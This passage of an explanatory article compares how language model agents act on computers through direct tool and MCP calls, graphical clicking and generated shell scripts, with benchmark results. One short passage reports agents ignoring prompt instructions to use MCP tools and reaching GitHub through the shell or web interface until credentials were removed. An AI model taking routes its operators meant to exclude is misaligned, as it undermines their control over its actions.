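# How language model agents act on computers: direct calls, graphical input and generated scripts

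## How a language model acts on a computer

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action on a computer, receives the result and chooses again. The model by itself only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. As part of an agent, it can edit files, run programs, search the web and fill in forms. Usually a person has asked for an outcome in ordinary English and left the steps to the agent. Two well-known agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, write and repair software.

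A model's interface is the set of actions it may take on a computer and the format in which it writes them and receives their results. There are broadly three kinds. With direct calls, the model issues one named operation at a time, such as "delete this file", and waits for the result before choosing the next. With graphical input, it uses the mouse and keyboard on a screen presented to it as images or as a list of controls. With generated scripts, it writes a program that exists as text before it runs and that a person can keep and run again.

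The choice between direct calls, graphical input and scripts affects how well a user can understand, correct and undo what the agent did, what an attacker can exploit, and whether repeating a task gives the same result. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) argues for scripts. It proposes a natural language shell, a program that would let people operate a computer by making requests in ordinary language.

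### From prompt to action

Models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text. For Anthropic's Claude models a token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the serving software converts the scores into probabilities, and it draws one token by chance. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters. If zᵢ is the score of token i and τ the temperature, the probability of that token is

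pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the top score. Even then, Pozo Ramos warns in *temperature*, the output is not identical every time because of how the servers compute. Anthropic's programming interface no longer accepts any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

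A language model produces text, which cannot by itself change anything on a disk. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that the model can express the intent to use a tool, but other software has to carry it out. This software is called the harness. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the relation as agent = model + harness.

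*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, the current directory, the user's request and a description of the sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with structured arguments. If the response is a tool call, the harness performs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

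A tool's definition is short. Codex's main tool is named "shell" and has a one-line description and a few parameters, including the command to run, the directory to run it in and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the model fills in the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, with an identifier that links the output to the call.

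A longer run repeats this cycle. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how Claude Code handles the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model requests a test run, which returns three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and requests another test run, and the tests pass. It then writes a sentence to the user, and the loop ends. The full sequence of observations and actions in a run is called its trajectory.

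A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the prompt has to include any information about earlier steps that the model will use. The prompt therefore grows during a run, but a model can accept only a limited number of tokens at once. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that represents the model's understanding of the conversation so far. Late in a long run, the model's input can therefore differ considerably from the plain record of what happened.

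*Harness* is a slippery word. Software testers used it long before language models for the scripts that run a program under test, and researchers still use it for the suites that grade models on benchmarks. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for the agent kind:

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation
- a tool interface through which the model can perceive and alter its surroundings
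- management of what enters and leaves the prompt
- at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys, such as a limit or a check on the result

### What the actions reach

Every program on a computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the files, memory and devices. To open or delete a file, a program sends the kernel a request known as a system call. People usually work with the kernel indirectly, through a shell, which reads typed commands and starts the programs they name, or a graphical desktop, which shows windows and icons and responds to a mouse. A shell is the usual example of a command-line interface (CLI). It is also a small programming language, so anyone can save a series of commands in a file and run it later as a script.

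All of these routes end at the kernel. When somebody presses Delete in a file manager, the file manager makes the system calls. The routes differ in what comes back, though. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes both screen agents and command-line agents with one pair of expressions:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)  and  aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | cₜ, yₜ)

In the first formula, s is the computer's state, a is the action that changes it, and T is whatever the computer does in response. In the second, the model π draws its next action from a probability distribution (~ means "drawn from"), given the latest feedback y and the context c, which is roughly the prompt so far. Neither a screen agent nor a command-line agent observes s itself. A screen agent receives y as a screenshot, a grid of coloured pixels, while a command-line agent receives it as text with an exit code, a number that indicates whether a program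 succeeded or failed.

### One task in three forms

Gyawali and colleagues use a small example to show how much an ordinary request leaves open: "Delete all log files in the /logs directory." A log file is a file in which a program records what it has been doing. Suppose that /logs contains these six entries:

- `app.log` and `error.log`
- `app.log.1`, an older log that the system has renamed to make room for a new one
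- `.system.log`, which counts as hidden because its name begins with a dot
- `notes.txt`
- `archive`, a subdirectory with `march.log` inside it

With direct calls, the run might go like this, with the result of each call on the right:

```
list_directory("/logs")         ->  .system.log  app.log  app.log.1
                                    archive/  error.log  notes.txt
delete_file("/logs/app.log")    ->  ok
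delete_file("/logs/error.log")  ->  ok
list_directory("/logs")         ->  .system.log  app.log.1
                                    archive/  notes.txt
```

The model chooses each call after seeing the result of the previous one. If the first deletion had failed for lack of permission, the model could have made a different call next. The record contains only the two deletions, with no rule for which files to delete.

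In a file manager, the same job starts with a screenshot. The model finds the folder in the image and returns a double click at coordinates such as (412, 310). A second screenshot shows the folder's contents. The model clicks on `app.log`, clicks on `error.log` with the Control key down, presses Delete and takes another screenshot to check for a confirmation box. Many file managers move the files to a trash folder, whereas the calls above delete them outright.

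Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents an interface of this sort, with 17 actions such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming in. The model requests an action, and the developer's application performs it on a virtual display with its own windows and programs, then returns an image or a short acknowledgement. To save time, the model may send several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The application runs them in order and stops if one fails.

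As a script, the task looks like this:

```
for file in /logs/*.log; do
  if [ -f "$file" ]; then
    rm -- "$file"
  fi
done
```

The first line loops over every name in /logs that ends in `.log`, the second checks that the name belongs to a file rather than a directory, and the third deletes the file. The model writes the rule for what to delete before anything is deleted. It could write the script without having looked at /logs, and the script can run without the model.

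All three runs delete `app.log` and `error.log` and leave the rest. Is that what the user wanted? Gyawali and colleagues point out that the request does not settle whether files in subdirectories should go too, how the shell is to recognise a log file, or what should happen to hidden files such as `.system.log`. By any normal reading `app.log.1` is a log file, and it survived because its name ends in the wrong characters. A different script is just as faithful to the request:

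```
find /logs -type f -name '*.log' -delete
```

This one searches subdirectories and includes hidden files, so `march.log` and `.system.log` disappear as well.

The interface can determine whether a model acts on hidden files, even if nobody has considered the question. A plain directory listing from the kernel includes them, so the model using direct calls received `.system.log` in its listing and skipped it. Most file managers hide these files unless the user changes a setting, so the clicking model probably never saw `.system.log`. In the first script, the shell's `*` skips names that begin with a dot by default.

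The same three-way choice also applies to tasks that don't involve files. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with access to the calendar's programming interface can do this in one call, while an agent using the screen has to open the page, find the day, fill in the fields and press the button.

Real agents often mix the forms. A model normally runs a script through a tool call to the harness, and a one-line shell command is already close to being a script. In an example OpenAI gives developers, the model produces graphical input by writing Python code that uses PyAutoGUI, a library for moving the mouse and pressing keys. Researchers who want to compare the forms therefore have to restrict what each agent can do. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent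 the same desktop tasks, but barred the screen agents from running code and the command-line agents from editing the output files directly.

### The argument for generated code

The case for scripts in *NaSh* starts from how people use a shell. They develop a command, run it, inspect the result, and revert and try again if it is wrong. Gyawali and colleagues think that language models make developing a command easier but inspecting and reverting harder. Someone who wrote a command by hand has some idea where its effects will turn up, but someone who only asked for a result may not notice for a long time that files have appeared in a distant directory. Users who write a prompt can also overlook questions, like those about the log files, that writing the code might have forced them to face.

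The paper rejects both system calls and clicks as ways for the model to act on the system because of their "lack of explainability and repeatability".

1. **Models will sometimes act wrongly, so users must be able to find and correct faults.** Requests are ambiguous, and a model can take an unintended action even when the request is clear. Gyawali and colleagues expect reliability to improve but doubt that total confidence in a statistical system is possible.
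2. **When a model acts by calls or clicks, the fault lies in a decision the user cannot examine.** Suppose the model misreads the result of a system call and deletes the wrong file next. The deletion is there to see. What went wrong was the model's reaction to the result, and the user has no text of that reaction to open, debug and change.
3. **Model serving is nondeterministic, so a rerun may not reproduce the fault.** The ordinary way to study a fault is to make it happen again. If the same input can produce different output, the second run may go right, or go wrong somewhere else. As support the paper cites two blog posts about OpenAI's GPT-4 and a research paper on model architecture.
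4. **Users can read code, software can analyse it, and a computer can rerun it without the model.** Whatever variation there was in the writing of the script is over once the script exists. A user with some programming experience can also repair a faulty script instead of starting again.
5. **Hence the model should produce code.**

Gyawali and colleagues emphasize analysis most, since other systems already generated and executed code. They divide a script into individual commands and tests, such as `rm`, and the control flow that connects them through loops and branches. Some commands may be programs whose internals no tool can inspect, but the control flow can be analyzed with symbolic execution, which works out which inputs would send a program down each of its paths. NaSh would use this technique to generate test directories, so that a user could watch a script handle an awkward case before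 running it on real files.

The design runs the script in a sandbox, keeps the old versions of changed files so that each operation can be undone, and produces an effect summary, which is a short account of everything the run changed on the system. For the log-file script, the summary would list two deletions. The design covers the state of a single local machine, and it blocks network access and contact with other processes unless the user gives permission.

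Gyawali and colleagues propose a design for NaSh but do not evaluate it. They report no trial in which users looked for faults in scripts and in call records, and they do not report how often a repeated run differs from the first.

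## Direct calls: system calls, shell commands and tools

*NaSh* objects specifically to system calls, but its reasoning applies to every direct call. A direct call is a single operation whose result the model receives before it chooses the next one.

Direct calls exist at three levels. Here is the deletion of one file at each:

```
system call      unlink("/logs/app.log")
shell command    rm /logs/app.log
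tool call        {"name": "delete_file",
                  "arguments": {"path": "/logs/app.log"}}
```

System calls are the lowest level and the most tightly specified. The kernel offers a fixed set of them and can limit the size and type of their arguments. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that on systems that follow POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through the single call `read`. A shell command is one level up. For example, when the shell runs `rm`, it starts a program that asks the kernel to remove a file and makes dozens of other system calls, many just to load itself.

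A tool call runs a function that a developer wrote. The function may make a system call, start a shell command or contact a remote server, but the model is given only a description of it in ordinary language. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) warns that tools do not declare their side effects. An agent might read "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and call `delete_records` with a wildcard.

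### Why agents rarely write system calls

A program makes a system call by loading values into the processor and executing a special instruction. A model can't do this itself. A developer could wrap each system call in a tool, but this would be slow and expensive because the harness would have to send the growing prompt back to the model after every call. Printing a file, for example, takes at least four system calls, to open it, read it, write its contents to the screen and close it. With the shell command `cat README.md`, the model can print the file in one step.

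Models are also familiar with shell commands. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) note that the training data contain millions of examples from manuals and programming forums. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) classified the tool designs of common coding agents and put the shell at the lowest level.

Some research systems work closer to the kernel. In *Quine* (2026), each agent is an ordinary operating-system process that uses the system calls `fork` to start helpers, `exec` to continue itself and `exit` to stop. Du (2026), in *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics*, modifies Linux so that a program can state what it needs and a model composes a plan from small kernel operations. The kernel stores verified plans and reuses them to avoid waiting for the model each time. A stored plan is more like a script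 than a direct call.

In work on agents, "system call" can also mean something other than a request to the kernel. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a runtime that shares models and tools among several agents. Its "system calls" include `mem_read`, which fetches part of an agent's interaction history, `tool_run`, and `llm_generate`, which requests text from a model. These requests go to AIOS, which relies on the real kernel to reach the hardware. An `llm_generate` request goes from the agent's program to the model, not the other way round. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for tool calling in general.

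### One call from start to finish

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits. In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and the harness connects to it as a client. Suppose a server offers the `delete_file` tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies most of the steps that follow.

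1. The harness asks the server for its list of tools and puts the answer in the model's prompt. The entry for `delete_file` might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Permanently delete one file",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

2. The model writes the tool's name and its arguments, token by token, in the format shown earlier.
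3. The harness decodes the text. A missing bracket or a misplaced field ends the call at this point, before anything has happened to the file.
4. The harness may ask the user for permission, and the server must check the arguments. The schema above requires a path and requires it to be text. It can't establish that this is the right file.
5. The server runs its function, which makes the system call.
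6. The server returns text, an image or structured data, and the harness adds this to the prompt.

The server reports errors in two ways. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the harness may or may not pass on to the model. If the tool fails, for example because a date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. Harnesses should show these explanations to the model so it can correct the call and retry.

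Since the July 2026 release, the protocol has kept no session between calls. To keep track of something across calls, such as a shopping basket, a server returns an identifier that the model has to copy into each later call.

To use shell commands, the model needs only a short description of the shell in its prompt. The model writes `rm /logs/app.log` and the harness passes the line to the shell, which splits it into words, interprets quotation marks, replaces wildcards with matching file names and starts the program. The harness then returns the exit code and anything the program printed, which is nothing when `rm` succeeds. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* that the main difference is that MCP puts a description of every operation into the request, while the command line relies on what the model learned in training.

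The MCP specification lets a tool return data in a fixed structure but does not require it. In the specification's own example, a weather tool returns a few lines of ordinary text. Malik and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they count predictable output as an advantage of MCP. They contrast MCP tools, which they say return data in a fixed structure, with directory listings, whose layout varies between versions of Unix.

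### The same operations in two notations

Would a model behave differently if only the notation changed? Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, tested this with a method they call MICA (Matched Interface Comparison and Analysis). They used three simulated environments that communicate in text: ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores, WebShop, where it looks for products to buy, and ScienceWorld, where it carries out school science tasks. For each environment they wrote one list of operations and generated both interfaces from it. To walk to a desk in ALFWorld, the model had to write one of these:

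```
MCP   {"name": "alfworld__go",
       "arguments": {"destination": "desk 1"}}
CLI   bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'
```

The software decoded both into the same internal action, then checked and executed it in the same way. Six models each attempted 334 tasks through both interfaces at temperature zero. ALFWorld scores are percentages of tasks completed, while scores in the other two environments range from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

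| Model | ALFWorld CLI | ALFWorld MCP | WebShop CLI | WebShop MCP | ScienceWorld CLI | ScienceWorld MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
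| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

On ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B completed 56.7% of the tasks with commands but only 20.1% with MCP calls. The failure rate for attempted actions can't explain the gap, because it was 22.6% with each interface. On WebShop, the same model did about five points better with MCP.

That cell is also an outlier. The other 17 gaps are about ten points or less and average half a point in favour of MCP. The CLI scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. The experiment shows that notation can greatly affect a particular model's score on a particular kind of task, but it gives no reason to prefer one notation in general.

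Quotation marks caused some of the errors. In one WebShop task, a model put the search phrase "men's dress shirts" in single quotes, so the apostrophe closed the quotation early and the decoder rejected the command. The model dropped the apostrophe and continued, but ran out of steps before finishing, whereas the MCP run for the same task succeeded. MCP calls had other errors. In one ALFWorld run, the model put the arguments next to the tool's name instead of in the arguments field.

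Shi and colleagues then tried to repair such slips in two steps. After a failure, the model chose an action in a neutral format, then had to express exactly that action in MCP or CLI form. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. So in some of the failures, the model had chosen a workable action but written it incorrectly.

They also froze 338 moments from the runs and mixed parts of the interfaces to find out which part matters, for example by describing the operations in MCP style but requiring the reply as a command. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, changing the reply format from MCP to CLI raised the share of undecodable replies from 1% to 87%. But in complete runs, only 5.7% of this model's CLI attempts failed for any reason, so the frozen moments are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in practice.

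Shi and colleagues compared each MCP run with the CLI run for the same task and looked for the first step at which the two differed in the action, in whether it failed or in how the model recovered. They found such a step in 1,889 of 2,004 pairs (94.3%). This is evidence that runs differ, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the interface. The paper gives no comparable figure for two runs with the *same* interface, and a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output. An ALFWorld run can also last 50 actions, and one difference anywhere is enough for the pair to count. Some of the differences were harmless. In a ScienceWorld task about growing an orange plant, the two runs referred to the seed in different words, later converged on the same action and both succeeded.

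MICA carefully matches the two interfaces, holding constant the model, starting state, available operations, checks, execution and step limits. But this matching removes most of what makes a command line useful. The CLI accepts one command from a fixed list per turn, so a model can't join commands, store a result in a variable, write a loop or use familiar programs such as `grep`. Models also couldn't have learned commands such as `bench alfworld go` from years of forum posts. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing the same direct call, and doesn't show whether a real shell is better than a real set of tools.

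### Real tools and a real shell

Alier Forment and colleagues compared MCP tools with shell commands on a software task on GitHub, a site that hosts code. The agents had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a request to merge the change and report the number of files in a directory. Agents used GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, in some runs and a shell with GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, in others. The study covered seven harnesses (which the paper calls scaffoldings) and five models. After each run, the researchers inspected the repository instead of relying on the agent's report.

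In 13 cases, the same harness and model completed the task with both MCP and the CLI. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the CLI run, with a median ratio of 0.93.

To see how much token use varies by chance, the researchers repeated the configurations that used locally hosted models three times without changing anything. The repeat that used the most tokens typically used 1.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest, and in the worst case 5.4 times as many. Nine of the 13 ratios lie between 0.61 and 1.30, which is within the typical variation. The ratio of 29 is too large to explain this way, but it comes from a single pair of runs, and in one of them a 27-billion-parameter model made 108 tool calls. Alier Forment and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. The two interfaces were equally reliable in the repeats, with 25 of 29 runs completed on each.

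The harness made a larger and more consistent difference. With that same 27-billion-parameter model and only a command line, the task took 17,416 input tokens in a minimal harness called Tau and 306,490 in qwen-code. Much of a harness's token use comes from what it sends with every request. Claude Code sent 27 definitions of its own tools even when the agent had only the command line, and 74 in total with the MCP server attached. Another harness, Hermes, sent seven, two of which let the model look up and call the rest on demand. Its median MCP run used about a third as many tokens as the median runs of harnesses that sent the full list, but the study included only one harness of this kind, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

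In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers attached the MCP server in 21 runs and confirmed that it was connected, but only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively. Others did the work through the shell or contacted GitHub's web interface directly. Instructions in the prompt made little difference, but removing the credentials that the alternative route required solved the problem. Any study of this type may be measuring a mixture of interfaces if it records only which interface an agent had, and not which one it used.

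### Adding structured tools to a shell

Xu and colleagues kept the harness and the task fixed and changed only the tools. Three models tried to repair 65 real bugs, ten times each, with six different sets of tools, making 11,700 runs in all. In the basic set-up, the agent had only a shell. A second version added four simple tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files, all of which the shell could already do. In a third version, the model wrote blocks of Python code instead of calling tools.

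For a given model, success rates were similar throughout. The differences appeared in whether a model that could fix a bug did so every time. If c of n attempts at a bug succeed, the measure is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It gives the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all succeed. The measure is severe. A model that fixes a bug in nine attempts out of ten has a pass^5 of 0.5 and a pass^9 of only 0.1. The averages for k = 9 were:

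| Model | Shell only | Shell and simple tools | Python blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.252 |

The simple tools helped all three models, but they helped the weakest, Qwen3Coder-30B, by far the most. This is probably because it made fewer mistakes with them. With only a shell, it averaged 1.64 edits that left the code broken and 0.96 malformed commands per run. The tools reduced these to 0.19 and 0.01. The stronger models rarely made such mistakes even without the tools.

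The Python column shows that agents needed fewer steps when they wrote code at each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, needed 55 on average instead of 80. But writing code did not make repeated success more likely, and made it slightly less likely for two of the models. This is weak evidence against the argument in *NaSh*, because the models wrote new code on every attempt, whereas *NaSh* recommends keeping a script and running it again. Pass^k also doesn't measure repeatability, since an agent scores 1 if it repairs a bug in ten different ways and 0 if it makes the same wrong change ten times.

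### Is a pipeline a call or a script?

The boundary between a direct call and a script is least clear in the shell, where a single line can do a great deal. A pipeline joins programs so that the output of one becomes the input of the next:

```
find /logs -type f -name '*.log' -print0 | xargs -0 rm --
```

Here `find` lists every file under /logs whose name ends in `.log`, and `xargs` passes the names to `rm`. The harness handles the command as one tool call with one result, which suggests a direct call. But the command is also text that anyone can save and rerun, like a script.

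A command is better classed as a script if the computer acts on an intermediate result that the model hasn't seen. Being text doesn't make a command a script, since the direct call `rm /logs/app.log` is text too. A pipeline from `find` to `rm` is a script, however short, because `rm` deletes whatever `find` has found, and the model learns which files were deleted only afterwards, if at all. `rm /logs/*.log` is also a very small script, because the shell works out which files match and the model doesn't see the list first.

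The test applies to what the model wrote, regardless of what the machine then runs. If a developer supplies a tool named `clean_logs` that contains the same pipeline, a model that calls it makes a direct call. The developer wrote the rule for choosing files, so the user won't find it in the model's output.

Pipelines have weaknesses that a sequence of separate calls avoids. The record contains only the command and its final output, and in this example `rm` prints nothing, so the record omits the names of the deleted files. Malik and colleagues describe a pipeline that counts lines. If a new version of the first program prints an extra header line, the count is wrong and no error appears. With separate calls, the model would receive the intermediate output and might detect the extra line.

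Agents sometimes combine several operations in one shell command. Xu and colleagues broke down the shell commands in their experiment into basic operations, such as reading a file or running a test. Qwen3Coder-30B averaged 1.15 operations per command, Kimi-K2.5 1.40 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.50. With simple tools available, the two stronger models used about 20% more input tokens, apparently because they took several turns to do what they had previously done in one command. A capable agent's shell log is therefore likely to contain a fair number of small scripts as well as single operations.

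## Graphical input, and how it compares with programmatic access

An agent can only use tools and commands that somebody has provided. Many applications have no public application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Wang, Li and Chen (2026) note in *From Imperative to Declarative* that this limits agents that depend on APIs. But nearly every application has windows and buttons, so an agent with a mouse and keyboard can in principle operate anything a person can. Graphical input is slow, because the agent has to look at the screen, find its target, act and look again. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

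### Looking, pointing and checking

To act on a screenshot, the model has to decide what to do, such as select `app.log`, then find that file in the image and give its position in pixels. Researchers call this second step grounding. The click contains no file name, so if it lands one row too low, it selects `error.log`, and pressing Delete removes the wrong file.

Grounding, the ability to find targets on a screen, has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 92.7% for the model of that name and 76.9% for the company's previous best, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misses add up over a long sequence. If an agent hit each target at those rates and never corrected a miss, it would complete a six-click sequence 63% of the time with the newer model and 21% with the older one. Real agents can do better because they may see the miss in the next screenshot.

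Harnesses can avoid coordinates where the operating system describes the screen in text. Windows, macOS, Linux and Android can all supply an accessibility tree, a list of on-screen controls with their types and names. It exists mainly so that software such as screen readers can describe windows to people who can't see them. UFO-2, a Windows agent from Microsoft, labels the controls and puts the labels in the prompt. With letters as labels, the log folder might look like this:

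```
A   Button     New
B   ListItem   app.log
C   ListItem   error.log
```

The model can then choose B, and anyone who has the list can tell which file that is. But the list's quality depends on the information the application supplies. Wang and colleagues point out that Windows programs from the XP era often supply none, and that games and specialised graphics programs often bypass standard controls. Even Excel's description of its Name Box leaves out that the user has to press Enter after typing there.

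After each action, the harness takes another screenshot, which the model uses to judge whether the action worked. In *OpenComputer*, a test of agents on desktop applications, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a step took 16.5 seconds on average with GPT-5.4 and 20.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person can adjust a mouse three to five times a second. Dragging a scrollbar to the right place is therefore harder for a model, which sees only occasional still pictures, than for a person, who can watch it move.

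### Why navigation makes runs long

Many of the clicks in an office task don't change the document. Wang and colleagues give the example of making the background of every slide in PowerPoint blue:

```
Design -> Format Background -> Solid fill -> Fill Color -> Blue -> Apply to All
```

The last two clicks carry out the user's request, and the first four mostly bring those buttons into view. Menus like these suit people, who find it easier to recognise a command than to remember its name. Word, Excel and PowerPoint each have more than 4,000 controls, too many to use on one screen, and some are over ten levels deep.

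A model can send several clicks in one reply, but only to controls it can already see. After opening a menu, it needs another screenshot to locate the items. Each extra round adds a model call and another chance of error, and an early error makes the clicks that follow go wrong too.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is the Declarative Model Interface (DMI). An interface is declarative if its user states a result, and imperative if its user lists the actions that lead there. With DMI, the model names the control it wants and ordinary software does the navigating. In simplified form, the blue background becomes:

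```
visit(["Blue", "Apply to All"])
```

Other functions set the state of a control, as in `set_scrollbar_pos(80%)`, or return its text.

To find the way, DMI uses a map of the application, which its software makes before any agent runs:

1. The software records the visible controls, clicks one and records any new controls that appear. By repeating this, it builds a graph in which each control is a node and each link is a click that reveals another control.
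2. It removes links that lead back to earlier controls, so that no route goes round in a circle.
3. It separates routes that meet. Word's colour palette opens from Font Color, Outline Color and Underline Color, so "Blue" alone could mean three different changes. DMI makes a copy of a small group of controls for each route. Copying every group would make the map too long for GPT-5's limit of 400,000 tokens, so DMI stores large groups once and requires the model to name the entry point too.
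4. It writes the map as nested text, using about 15 tokens per control. The core of the map comes to about 15,000 tokens for Word or PowerPoint and 30,000 for Excel.

During a task, the model picks identifiers from this text. DMI works out the clicks from whatever window is open and retries if a control is slow to appear. In effect, it turns graphical input into a tool call. The record lists the controls the model chose rather than their coordinates.

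Wang and colleagues added DMI to UFO-2 and ran 27 Office tasks three times each. With GPT-5, the success rate rose from 44.4% to 74.1%, and the average successful run needed 4.61 model calls instead of 8.16. Three calls in every run are UFO-2's own overhead, so the rest of the run took about 1.6 calls instead of 5.2.

When GPT-5 had the map but still had to do the clicking itself, its success rate was 42.0%, slightly lower than with no map. DMI mainly removed mechanical failures, in which the model went wrong in locating, reaching or handling a control. These accounted for 21 of the 45 failed runs without DMI and only about four of 21 with it. In most of the other failures with DMI, the model misunderstood the task or what a control does.

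Someone has to prepare DMI for each application. The exploration that builds the map takes less than three hours, and manual work such as marking buttons that open other programs takes about a day and a half. A new version of the application needs a new map. Web pages change too often to map this way, and a freehand drawing is hard to describe as the state of a control, so the agent must return to ordinary clicking for some work.

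### Scores on OSWorld

OSWorld is a widely used test of agents on real desktop software. Its tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a revised version of the test. In July 2025, the best model that worked through the screen alone completed 43.9% of the tasks. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%. The best agent with an extra channel for running code, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, completed 90.2%. Most of the results come from a single run. The screen-only label describes how an agent sends its actions, and such an agent could still open a terminal window and type commands into it.

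A harder successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a written guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and dealing with a new message that arrives while it is working.

OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of each task against about 27 checkpoints. Its partial score is the share of checkpoints met, and its strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. An agent that met 26 of 27 checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of about 96% and a strict score of zero.

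Steel collects published results for the benchmark. These are some of them:

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI, on an offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
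| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |

Steel's list does not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Its results are hard to rank because the companies used different releases, graders and subsets. Apart from the modified run of Claude Fable 5.1, the highest strict score is 32.0%, so the best agents still left something wrong or undone in about two thirds of the tasks.

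OpenAI also simulated response times and estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is well below the human median for the full set of tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it could fill out forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed". But the model's partial score was 72.6%, so it missed more than a quarter of the checkpoints on average.

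OSWorld 2.0 lets agents combine graphical input with code. Its harness supplies screenshots and accepts mouse and keyboard actions, but an agent can also open a terminal on the desktop and write code there. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that in the first runs, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to these and 37% to the screen. All the scores in the table are therefore best read as scores for agents that can use both methods. Agents often lost track of a constraint or missed information that arrived during the task, but they rarely had trouble with basic clicking or coding.

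### One model, three interfaces

Leaderboards compare whole products. To compare interfaces, researchers have to hold the model constant, as Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) did in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They used 729 tasks on three kinds of business software: ServiceNow, which handles support requests (330 tasks), GitLab, which hosts code (192), and ERPNext, which manages a company's resources (207). Agents attempted each task in three ways:

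- **Tools.** The agent used publicly available MCP servers, with 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and seven for ERPNext.
- **Browser.** The agent operated the web pages through a program called Playwright.
- **Terminal.** The agent had a shell and a file system, and could send requests to each platform's API.

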